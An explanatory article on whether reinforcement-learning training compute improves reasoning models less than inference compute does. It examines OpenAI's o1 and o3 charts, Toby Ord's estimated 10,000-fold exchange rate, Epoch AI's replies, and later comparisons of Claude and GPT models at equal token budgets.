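# Whether RL training compute buys less than inference compute in reasoning models

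## Two ways of spending compute on a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading AI companies soon had their own. Using more compute (the arithmetic that processors carry out) can make such a model better at hard problems in two ways. The developer can train it with more reinforcement learning, or RL, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Whoever runs the finished model can also let it work for longer on each question. How much each method improves results is disputed, and the answer bears on where further progress will come from and who will have to pay for it.

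### How a model learns to reason

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The result is the base model. OpenAI has published little about how it turned a base model into o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own procedure in some detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started from a base model that it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

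A base model can already solve some competition problems, though unreliably. In one such problem, from the 1989 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), adding the same whole number to 36, 300 and 596 gives the squares of three consecutive terms of an arithmetic progression, and the solver must find that number. The answer is 925, because the sums are 961, 1,225 and 1,521, which are the squares of 31, 35 and 39. Finding the answer takes some algebra, but a program can check a solution by comparing its final answer with 925.

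RL with checkable rewards is built on that difference. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 separate attempts at a problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer is right. Nobody grades the working, but a second reward of equal weight goes to attempts that put the working and the answer in the required format. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, 925, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then without the format reward the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The network is then updated to make the tokens of attempts with positive scores more likely and those of attempts with negative scores less likely, with a cap on how far one update can move the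 model. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, none differs from the average and the problem contributes nothing to that round.

DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. RL training compute is the compute used to generate these attempts and update the network after them.

Thinking tokens are the working that a model writes on its way to an answer. DeepSeek did not reward length, but the model's attempts still grew to thousands of tokens during training, and it doubled back and tried alternatives more often. At step 8,200 the developers raised the limit on a single attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and the attempts became much longer and more accurate. Over the whole run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training improved the model's methods and also led it to spend far more tokens on every problem.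 Much of the argument over RL is about how much of the gain came from each change.

### What the developer pays once and what users pay every time

A developer pays for RL training compute once, and the cost is the same whether the improved model serves a thousand people or a hundred million.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers. The model runs once for every token it writes, so ten times as many thinking tokens take roughly ten times the compute. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a usual range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens per answer. Customers do not see these tokens but pay for them as output, and they can adjust the amount of thinking with an effort setting. OpenAI's *o1* page lists a price of $60 per million output tokens, so using 10,000 thinking tokens adds 60 cents to the cost of each answer.

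Inference compute can also be spent on more attempts instead of longer ones. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reports that the model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems on average with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a separate scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The charts that people argue about show the single-attempt figure, called pass@1, and "more inference compute" in that argument nearly always means longer thinking.

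The AIME is a three-hour exam for US high-school students who have done well in an earlier round. It has 15 problems, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and there is no partial credit, which makes it easy to grade by machine and hard to pass by guessing. The median entrant in 2024 solved 5 problems. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose chat model at the time, averaged 1.8 and o1 averaged 11.1. The exam is a rather coarse measure, since one problem on one paper is worth almost 7 percentage points. It also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement, because by April 2025 OpenAI's next large reasoning model, o3, had scored 98.4% on that year's exam when it could run Python code.

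### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

OpenAI's charts plot accuracy on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Each step of equal width on a logarithmic axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100), whereas on an ordinary axis it adds the same amount (10, 20, 30). Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100 and four are a factor of 10,000.

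A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress. What it means is that accuracy rises by a fixed number of percentage points every time compute grows tenfold. The first ten points might cost ten machines and the next ten a hundred. The term for this is log-linear, and as a formula it reads

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the slope, the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase. Two invented lines, both starting from 30%, show what the slope does:

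| Compute | Accuracy at 20 points per tenfold | Accuracy at 10 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 30% | 30% |
| 10x | 50% | 40% |
| 100x | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000x | 90% | 60% |
| 10,000x | (110%) | 70% |

Going from 30% to 70% takes 100 times the compute on the steeper line and 10,000 times on the shallower one. Halving the slope doubles the orders of magnitude needed for the same gain, which squares the compute multiplier. This is manageable for a small gain, which might take about 10x instead of about 3x, but prohibitive for a large one, where 1,000x becomes 1,000,000x. The difference is easy to miss on a plot because the shallower line looks only somewhat flatter.

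Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote a guide to such charts, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), for the research group Forethought. Most readers know logarithmic scales from charts like the one for Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means that the measured quantity grows exponentially. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that the compute needed for steady gains grows exponentially, so the chart makes the results look better than they are.

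Ord also separates two kinds of improvement. A new method may shift the whole line to the left, so that every level of accuracy takes, say, a third as much compute as before. Or it may make the line steeper, so that the saving grows as accuracy rises. His example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning in game-playing programs. When a program searches through all possible moves, the compute it needs rises exponentially with how far ahead it looks. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move, which halves the exponent and so doubles the slope.

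The bracketed 110% in the table is impossible. Accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%, so the full curve is S-shaped: it starts flat, climbs, then levels off at some ceiling. The straight stretch is the middle of the S. Over the range of compute that researchers usually test, a straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both to RL training runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly. The levelling off typically came at more compute than most such runs use. In mathematics, the fitted curves also predicted results well at up to twice the compute, but that is a small extrapolation when the argument is about factors of 10,000.

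### Why the o1 and o3 charts still matter

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement included two charts of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, one plotted against RL training compute and the other against the compute used for thinking. In both charts, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against a logarithmic compute axis, which OpenAI left unnumbered.

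OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and it replaced o1 in ChatGPT. In the launch post, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. The launch video also showed a chart of accuracy during RL training for o1 and o3.

Both o1 and o3 are outdated by December 2026. OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT and is scheduled to shut it down for developers on 11 December 2026, and it recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. The description of o1 on its page as the "previous full o-series reasoning model" now understates its age.

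People still argue over the charts mostly because so little has replaced them. Companies often treat the training curves of their best models as confidential, as Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint of November 2025. Published RL curves rarely have compute on the axis. *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, plots accuracy against training steps. Because the attempts get longer as training goes on, a late step takes more compute than an early one, so a reader cannot use that chart to work out the gain per tenfold increase in compute.

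*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) is one exception. It measures RL training in GPU hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran, and fits S-curves to the results. But it scores its models on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, so its slopes are not directly comparable with slopes on AIME. OpenAI's two charts are still almost the only ones that plot RL compute and thinking compute separately against the same exam for a first-generation commercial frontier model.

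Ord first published his reading of the pair on 20 October 2025, in the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*. He claims that RL training compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match what a 100-fold increase in inference compute achieves. He concludes that the easy gains from RL are nearly over and that most further progress will have to come from longer thinking, which adds a cost to every use. The main reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, appeared on 16 February 2026 in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI whose posts give their writers' views, not necessarily the organisation's. It argues that a few points on unnumbered axes cannot support so exact a figure, that better RL methods have probably steepened the slope since, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast in any case.

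## What the slopes in OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts show

Ord's factor of 10,000 is based on three series of data points, two from the o1 announcement and one from the o3 launch video. OpenAI published them as evidence that more compute of either kind helps, but gave no slopes. Ord calculated the slopes from accuracies he read off the images, so his result depends on how precisely the images can be read and on what OpenAI held constant during the measurements.

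### The two o1 panels

The o1 announcement puts two charts side by side with the same vertical scale. The left chart shows RL training compute, which OpenAI calls train-time compute, and the right chart shows inference compute, or test-time compute. Each dot on the left is presumably a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through RL, and each dot on the right is presumably the trained model thinking for a particular length of time. OpenAI says only that o1 consistently improves with more of either, and that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training.

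Three o1 researchers presented the same trends at an online OpenAI event in October 2024. One of them, Ahmed El-Kishky, said the training trend let the company keep improving a model with RL beyond pre-training. He found the thinking trend "even more interesting" because it gave developers a new quantity to scale, but he gave no figures for either slope.

The horizontal axes have no numbers, but readers can work out their span from the minor tick marks, which crowd together before each power of ten on a logarithmic axis. In his October 2025 essay, Ord judged that both axes cover almost exactly two orders of magnitude. His preprint, published the next month, reproduces a later OpenAI version of the chart with relative compute figures on the axes, which confirm the span. That version probably comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which has a figure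 on how RL training and thinking affect results in competition mathematics.

The rightmost dot in each panel represents about 100 times as much compute as the leftmost. The absolute amounts, in processor-hours or tokens, are unknown, so readers can't calculate the cost of a tenfold increase from the chart alone.

### From two slopes to a factor of 10,000

Ord reads the right-hand panel as showing that 100 times the inference compute raises o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, and the left-hand panel as showing that 100 times the RL training compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. By the same rule, 10 times the RL compute gives about the same gain as 3 times the inference compute.

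The "about half" figure is rounded. Over two orders of magnitude of compute, the thinking line gains 60 points and the RL line gains 33, so their slopes are 30 and 16.5 points per order of magnitude. At the RL slope, a 60-point gain takes 3.64 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300x the compute. The chart from the o3 launch rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, a slope of 15.5. At that slope, a 60-point gain takes 3.87 orders of magnitude, or about 7,400x.

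| Row of dots | Accuracy | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Compute for a 60-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking | 20% to 80% | 100x | 30 | 100x |
| o1, RL training | 33% to 66% | 100x | 16.5 | about 4,300x |
| o1 and o3, RL training | 26% to 88% | 10,000x | 15.5 | about 7,400x |

So 10,000x is rounded up, and would be exact only if the RL slope were 15. The thinking line is still 1.8 or 1.9 times as steep as the RL line, close to the factor of two that Ord uses. The rounding hardly matters for small gains. A gain of 15 points takes about 3.2 times the thinking and 8 or 9 times the RL compute, compared with 10 times the RL compute under Ord's rule.

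Errors in reading the dots could matter more than the rounding. Suppose Ord's reading of the o1 training panel is off by three points at each end, which is less than half of one problem on a 15-problem exam. If the true line runs from 30% to 69%, a 60-point gain takes about 1,200x the training compute. If it runs from 36% to 63%, the same gain takes about 28,000x. The ratio of the slopes stays between 1.5 and 2.2 across that range, so the conclusion that the RL line is shallower is fairly safe, but the compute multiplier could be several times too high or too low.

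Ord also has to extrapolate a good deal, because the o1 training panel contains no 60-point gain. He extends a line measured over a 100x range of training compute to a range more than 40 times as wide, and to accuracies outside those plotted. The o3 chart is useful mainly because it covers that wider range.

### The o3 training chart

This chart plots AIME accuracy against training compute, for o1 over three orders of magnitude and for o3 over one more. Ord drew a line on it with the slope of his rule, from 20% to 80% over a 10,000x increase in compute, and the dots climb at about that rate. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an earlier post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, reports that OpenAI showed the chart 18 minutes and 45 seconds into the launch video and that the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen.

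The horizontal axis most likely shows RL training compute, though how OpenAI counts that compute is unknown. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scores around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. Epoch AI argues that if the axis showed all training compute, that version would have had far too little to score so well on an exam that leading models struggled with until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to build many versions of o1 on highly incomplete pre-training. Epoch AI reads the first dot as 25% and Ord reads it as 26%, which is some reassurance about values read off the image.

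The o3 chart is a weaker check on the o1 panel than it looks. Three of its four orders of magnitude belong to o1, so some of its dots may come from the same training run as the earlier panel, although Ord notes that OpenAI used another version of the AIME benchmark. Only the last order of magnitude is certainly new, and it spans the change from o1 to o3, when OpenAI may also have changed the training problems, the RL algorithm or the base model. Epoch AI acknowledges in its post that innovations in data or algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models so far. Any such improvement would lift o3's dots above the level that ten times more of o1's training would have reached, so the slope for compute alone would be below 15.5.

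The top of the scale has the opposite effect, because a model at 88% has little left to gain. Ord himself observed in his guide for Forethought that lines like these look straight only between about 20% and 80%. The last few points would count for more on a log-odds scale, which uses the ratio of successes to failures and so has no upper limit. OpenAI has not published enough about the chart for anyone to say which effect is larger.

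### How long the model thought at each point

OpenAI does not say how long the model thought at each dot in either training chart, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. The RL slope measures the effect of training alone if every checkpoint thought for the same length of time, but if later checkpoints thought for longer, part of the slope comes from extra inference compute, whose effect the right-hand panel measures.

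Below the chart in the o1 announcement, OpenAI writes that it evaluated o1 at the maximal test-time compute setting unless otherwise specified. This note may not apply to the chart, since the right-hand panel varies the amount of thinking. Even if it does, the setting does not fix how long the model thinks. At the October event, someone asked how the model should decide how much compute to use on a question, and an OpenAI researcher answered that for now "it's up to the model". Under the same generous setting, an early checkpoint might stop after 500 tokens and a late one after 5,000.

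In the training run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the model's attempts grew longer as its accuracy rose. OpenAI's method may differ, but its researchers also describe a model that learned through RL to correct its mistakes and to try a second approach when the first fails, and both habits use tokens. These habits became more elaborate in o3. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 often wrote a slow but reliable brute-force program and compared its output with that of its faster program. This strategy emerged from RL and was not designed by hand. A model that checks its work this way scores higher partly because it does more computation on each problem.

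As a rough calculation, suppose that o1's thinking grew about threefold over the 100x increase in RL compute. At 30 points per tenfold increase in thinking, the extra length would account for about 15 of the 33 points. RL at a fixed length would account for the other 18, or 9 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and a 60-point gain would then take more than 4 million times the RL compute. If thinking had grown tenfold, it would account for 30 of the 33 points and leave almost nothing for RL. These figures probably overstate the effect, because an early checkpoint is likely to gain less from extra tokens than the finished model does, but modest growth in length would still be enough to change the answer.

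OpenAI does not seem to have measured all its o1 scores under the same conditions. It reports 74% for o1 on the 2024 AIME at the maximum setting, but scores reach roughly 80% in the right-hand panel, which varies thinking, and only about 66% in the left-hand panel, which varies training. The panels may use exams from other years or different versions of the model. The training scores may also come from tests with less thinking. If the last training dot were the finished model and both panels used the same problems, its 66% score would match the right-hand line at about a third of the longest thinking shown.

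The doubt is even greater for o3, because OpenAI increased both training compute and thinking by an order of magnitude. At the o1 panel's slope, ten times the thinking adds 30 points, about twice the gain from ten times the RL compute at the o3 chart's average slope. If o3's dots include even half of that extra thinking, the last stretch of the chart provides very little evidence about the effect of RL alone. However, longer thinking cannot explain all of o3's advantage, since OpenAI also reports that o3 beats o1 at equal latency and cost.

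If the RL slope includes gains from longer thinking, that would support Ord's broader view that RL helps mainly by making long answers productive. But it would weaken his exchange rate, because the effects of 100x more RL and 100x more thinking would no longer be separate. Some of the steepness of the thinking slope on the right also comes from the RL training on the left, since the model had already been through RL when its thinking time was varied. Giambattista Parascandolo, who leads a research team at OpenAI, told the October audience that GPT-2 with months to think would solve roughly the same problems as it does in a few milliseconds. He said that much the same was true of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

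### How much the charts can support

Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter criticizes the charts for having unnumbered axes and few data points, and adds that scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders cannot see.

The labelled version of the chart in Ord's preprint largely resolves the first complaint, because the labels show relative compute, which is all that is needed to calculate a slope.

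The charts have few data points, and Ord has much better supporting evidence for the inference slope than for the RL slope. He finds that the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME benchmark rises from 20% to 80% with 100x more thinking. He finds roughly the same slope in several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for language models. He concedes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. For RL, he knows of no OpenAI training curve on any benchmark other than AIME, which consists entirely of short-answer mathematics problems. His remaining checks are indirect comparisons of how many tokens o1, o3 and GPT-5 each need for a given score. The newsletter describes the o3 curve and these comparisons as "broadly consistent" with his estimate.

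Ord also argues that no other leading company can be getting notably better returns from RL, because their base models and reasoning models perform about as well as OpenAI's. This argument is weak because two companies can start and finish at similar scores after using very different amounts of RL compute, and they keep those amounts confidential.

None of these checks reveals the hidden details, the most important of which is thinking length. Answering the question would require one more data series from OpenAI, showing the accuracy of successive o1 checkpoints at a fixed number of tokens.

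The newsletter's writer still agrees with Ord that adding inference compute often looks more efficient than adding RL for tasks that a model can solve by thinking longer. He adds that the returns to inference might be even better than Ord's figures suggest, because the figures mostly leave out methods such as making many attempts and choosing the best. But RL can also make a model able to solve tasks that the earlier model could not solve with any amount of thinking, and for those tasks there is no exchange rate between RL and inference compute. AIME was a poor benchmark for finding such tasks, because o1 already solved some of its problems at the lowest level of thinking on the chart.

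The writer also has reason to expect that the RL line has steepened since. RL was a small part of OpenAI's training costs when it built o1 and o3, so the company had little incentive to make it efficient. A ratio of nearly two reasonably describes how OpenAI's first two large reasoning models improved on one mathematics exam. Treating it as a general property of RL, as the 10,000x rule does, requires evidence from other models and training methods.

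## Comparing models that think for the same length

OpenAI has not published the accuracy of successive o1 checkpoints at a fixed number of tokens, but anyone can run two released models on the same exam and count the tokens each one writes. If accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of answer length, the later model's line usually lies above and to the left of the earlier one's. The vertical gap is the number of points the later model gains at equal length, and the horizontal gap is the factor by which it cuts the tokens needed for an equal score. If the later model also thinks for longer, it moves further along its own line, and the extra points it gains there come from inference compute.

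When the lines are straight and parallel, either gap between them, vertical or horizontal, determines the other. If the lines rise 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a vertical gap of 15 points corresponds to a horizontal gap of half an order of magnitude, so the later model needs about a third of the tokens to reach the same score.

### From Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7

Ord's main comparison of this kind is between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" or give it a token budget, so this one model supplies a line of points for different lengths of thinking.

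Anson Ho and Arden Berg were the first to analyse the pair, in Epoch AI's August 2025 article *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. For a family of models, they fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. They divided that amount by the ordinary model's actual training compute to get the compute-equivalent gain. For o1 over GPT-4o, the gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. For the Claude pair, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value around 10x.

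Ho and Berg divided the Claude gain between training and thinking. They counted the improvement from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as the effect of training, and the further improvement with extended thinking as the effect of inference compute. The two effects were roughly equal. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain means about 3x from each.

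Ho and Berg acknowledge a flaw in this division. Even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, so some of the improvement they attributed to training comes from longer reasoning. Extended thinking then multiplies the length by another 10 to 20.

In October 2025 Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, took the same data and corrected for the extra length. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at its various lengths and checked how far below it Sonnet 3.6 falls. On MATH level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of high-school competition problems, the distance is 6 points. He calls this the RL boost. Following the line to answers about 30 times as long adds another 28 points. He repeated the exercise on GPQA Diamond and on OTIS Mock AIME, an exam written to resemble the AIME:

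| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Total | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 34 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 24 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 49 points | 92% |

The Mock AIME figure depends partly on the straight-line fit, because Sonnet 3.6 scores close to 0% on that test and an S-curve is nearly flat near 0%. Ord therefore also tried S-curves, and the RL boost remained much the smaller part with each one.

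Most of the gap between Ord's result and Ho and Berg's comes from the two- to threefold increase in tokens. Ord's MATH line rises about 19 points per tenfold increase in length, so doubling or tripling the length adds 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg's method in effect counts those points as part of the RL boost, so training accounts for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 35% to 44% instead of 18%. The same adjustment raises training's share on Mock AIME from 8% to about a third, and on GPQA Diamond from 37% to around half. The match is only rough, since Ho and Berg measured in pre-training compute and Ord in percentage points. They mostly agree about the data but disagree about whether an answer that is longer by default counts as better training or as more thinking. For anyone interested in running costs, Ord's choice makes more sense, because customers pay for those tokens whatever the setting is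 called.

### The score nobody has

Both methods treat training and length as if each made its own contribution. To check that, one would need four scores on MATH level 5, and Ord has three of them. Relative to Sonnet 3.6 at its usual length, they are:

| | Usual length of Sonnet 3.6 | About 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.6 | 0 | unknown |
| Sonnet 3.7 | +6 | +34 |

If Sonnet 3.6 could use the extra tokens as well as Sonnet 3.7 does, it would also gain 28 points, and the advantage from RL would be 6 points at either length. If it gained nothing, because it stopped early or repeated itself, the advantage from RL would be 6 points for short answers and 34 for long ones. The second case is probably closer to the truth. Parascandolo's remark about giving GPT-4 months to think describes a model that gains nothing from extra tokens.

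Ord doesn't dispute this. He writes that RL taught the model to make productive use of chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long, but he points out that the 28-point gain comes only if someone pays for the extra tokens each time the model is used. Epoch AI accepts this point in its February 2026 reply. Harder tasks often take more steps, and the newsletter's writer sees little sign that more RL lets a model fit more steps into the computation for each token.

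The 82% figure is a fair estimate of how much of the gain customers would lose if they insisted on answers of the old length. It is far too high as an estimate of how much of the gain Anthropic could have had without RL, since that share may be close to zero. People who quote the figure as proof that RL produced only 18% of the gain are mistaking the first estimate for the second.

### A third of the tokens, twice over

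The Sonnet pair covers only the first step, from a model without long reasoning to a model with it. To see whether more RL keeps helping after that, Ord compares successive reasoning models using the horizontal gap. By his rule, 10 times the RL compute should improve scores about as much as 3 times the thinking. On OpenAI's chart, o3 matches o1's scores at about a third of the cost. OpenAI had reported using ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, so the result fits his rule.

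This agreement is weaker than it appears, because OpenAI's chart is titled "Cost vs performance", while Ord treats the gap as a saving in tokens. The two differ because the price per token changed. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks model prices on his weblog, noted that o3 was a bit cheaper than o1. If the price had fallen by a third, a threefold saving in cost would be a twofold saving in tokens. Then 10 times the RL compute would be worth only 2 times the thinking, and matching 100 times the thinking would take more than 4 million times the RL compute instead of 10,000 times.

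For the next step, from o3 to GPT-5, Ord finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported faults in real software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a similar saving, with GPT-5 with thinking outperforming o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, a factor of 2 to 5. On SWE-bench Verified alone, with both models at high effort, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scores 74.9% with 22% fewer output tokens than o3, which scores 69.1%. The saving is smaller there because GPT-5 also scores higher. At a lower effort setting, it could score closer to o3 and save more tokens.

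Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL compute produced this saving, because OpenAI reported the tenfold increase for o3 but published no such figure for GPT-5. Ord says only that the saving "would fit the expected pattern" of a further tenfold increase. An increase of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training, the stage that includes RL, and cites an estimate that its compute can grow tenfold every four months. GPT-5 followed o3 by just under four months. But Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI scaled post-training only as far as it could at the time, because going further would have required more experiments than it could fit in, or training data it didn't have.

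The result depends on how much more RL compute OpenAI used for GPT-5 than for o3, which is not known. If it used three times as much, a threefold reduction in tokens would mean that RL scales as well as thinking does. If it used 100 times as much, RL would need about four times as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same gain, and Ord's rule would greatly overstate the benefit of RL. Ord derives the figure of 10 times from the rule itself, so GPT-5 cannot test the rule. That leaves only the step from o1 to o3, which spans a single order of magnitude.

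The Sonnet data don't fit the rule well. At 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the 4-point boost on Mock AIME would correspond to less than a doubling of RL compute. Anthropic has not published how much it used, but turning a chat model into a reasoning model must have taken a larger increase than that. One possible explanation is that RL helps long answers much more than short ones, in which case Ord measured the boost at the length where it is smallest. Another, compatible with the first, is that answers grew longer during the runs in OpenAI's training charts, so some of the 15 points came from longer thinking.

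### What else changed between the models

A gap between two released models reflects everything the developer changed in between, not just RL training. This is the most common objection to the method, and the people who use the method raise it too. Ho and Berg describe their Claude estimate as reading tea leaves. They assume that Sonnet 3.7 is Sonnet 3.6 plus reasoning training, mainly because Anthropic called the version without extended thinking an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They say their pairing of GPT-4o with o3 is probably the most speculative, because OpenAI may well have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1.

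Some circumstantial evidence supports that suspicion. Willison lists 31 May 2024 as the training cut-off, the date at which a model's data stop, for both o3 and the GPT-4.1 models. He lists 30 September for GPT-5, so OpenAI must have changed at least some of the data again. DeepSeek publishes more about its training, but its models don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison either. It trained V3, the base of R1, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 had already picked up some of what R1's training added.

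An improved base model would raise the whole of Sonnet 3.7's line, and Ord would credit that gain to RL. As he notes, the true RL boost would then be even smaller than he found. The same applies to o3 and GPT-5. If better pre-training saved some of the tokens, the additional RL saved fewer, and RL compute achieves less than the rule implies. Confounding in its most likely form therefore strengthens Ord's pessimism about RL and makes only his exchange rate less precise, though critics usually raise it against him.

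A change in model size could have the opposite effect. A smaller model does less arithmetic per token, so it uses less compute to produce the same number of tokens. If OpenAI built o3 on a smaller base model than o1's, RL had to make up for the lost size before it could produce any visible gain, and a chart of accuracy against tokens would not show that part of the improvement. The lower price could reflect a smaller model, but it could equally reflect a lower profit margin or better hardware.

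A developer can also make RL more effective without more compute by improving the recipe, which is the algorithm, problems, rewards and settings used in training. Such gains should count in RL's favour when judging whether it has a future, but they have to be left out when estimating what ten times more of the same training would achieve. The SWE-bench comparison shows that even the effect of a prompt can be hard to separate from the effect of RL. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and the same prompt did not help o3. Perhaps RL had taught GPT-5 to act on that kind of instruction, or perhaps OpenAI wrote the prompt with GPT-5 in mind.

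### Newer models at equal budgets

Ord did the Sonnet analysis partly in response to two critics. By his account, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had said that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, had said that the jump in tokens was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling up RL. Ord believes his results refute both claims.

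You is more guarded in his own article for Epoch AI, which discusses the o3 launch chart. He thought RL could still be scaled up, but not by many more orders of magnitude. Once RL reached the size of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow as well. He still thought it very likely that o3 was below the ceiling. His view is largely consistent with that of Ord, who also expected one or two more tenfold increases before cheap scaling ended, but they differ on whether the models would keep needing more tokens.

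The Sonnet figures stop at the first reasoning model, so they cannot settle that or Hendrycks's claim. Two comparisons from 2026 include later models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by half-year of release and averaged the ten best scores at each token budget. The curves moved up over time, so newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, as Hendrycks would expect, but the slopes showed no steady trend. Ord had noticed something similar on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the curves for new models usually had the same slope as those for old ones.

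The number of tokens models could use before their scores levelled off also mostly grew. The only significant exception was on a test of reasoning over long inputs. This growth counts against You's idea of a one-off jump, although developers can also shorten a model's reasoning. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic made Sonnet 4 reason more briefly than Sonnet 3.7.

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by total training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10²⁵ needed 111,300, about 14 times fewer. This reduction is much larger than the factor of 3 that Ord finds for a tenfold increase in RL compute. But total compute is largely pre-training, and the models come from different companies and dates, so the groups differ in far more than compute. The same analysis includes a cleaner comparison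 between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with 9 times the compute and scored higher on every benchmark. Its slope ranged from more than 5 times the smaller model's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, to less than the smaller model's on a customer-service benchmark. If the benefit of thinking longer depends this much on the task, an exchange rate from AIME may not apply to programming or office work.

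The UK AI Security Institute ran the more controlled study. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model had the same prompts, tools and token budget. The budget ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark, one to three orders of magnitude more than evaluators usually allow. At the large budgets, the newer models usually scored higher because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test at one modest budget may miss much of this improvement.

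The problem of the unknown Sonnet score recurs several generations later, because a newer model's advantage at equal length depends on the length. This is consistent with Ruiloba Portilla's steady slopes, since an older model's curve can climb at the same rate as a newer one's and then level off sooner. The gap between them would then stay constant for a while and widen at longer lengths. Ord took his 4 to 9 points from the short end. An evaluator who did the same in the Institute's tests would have a good chance of underrating the newer model.

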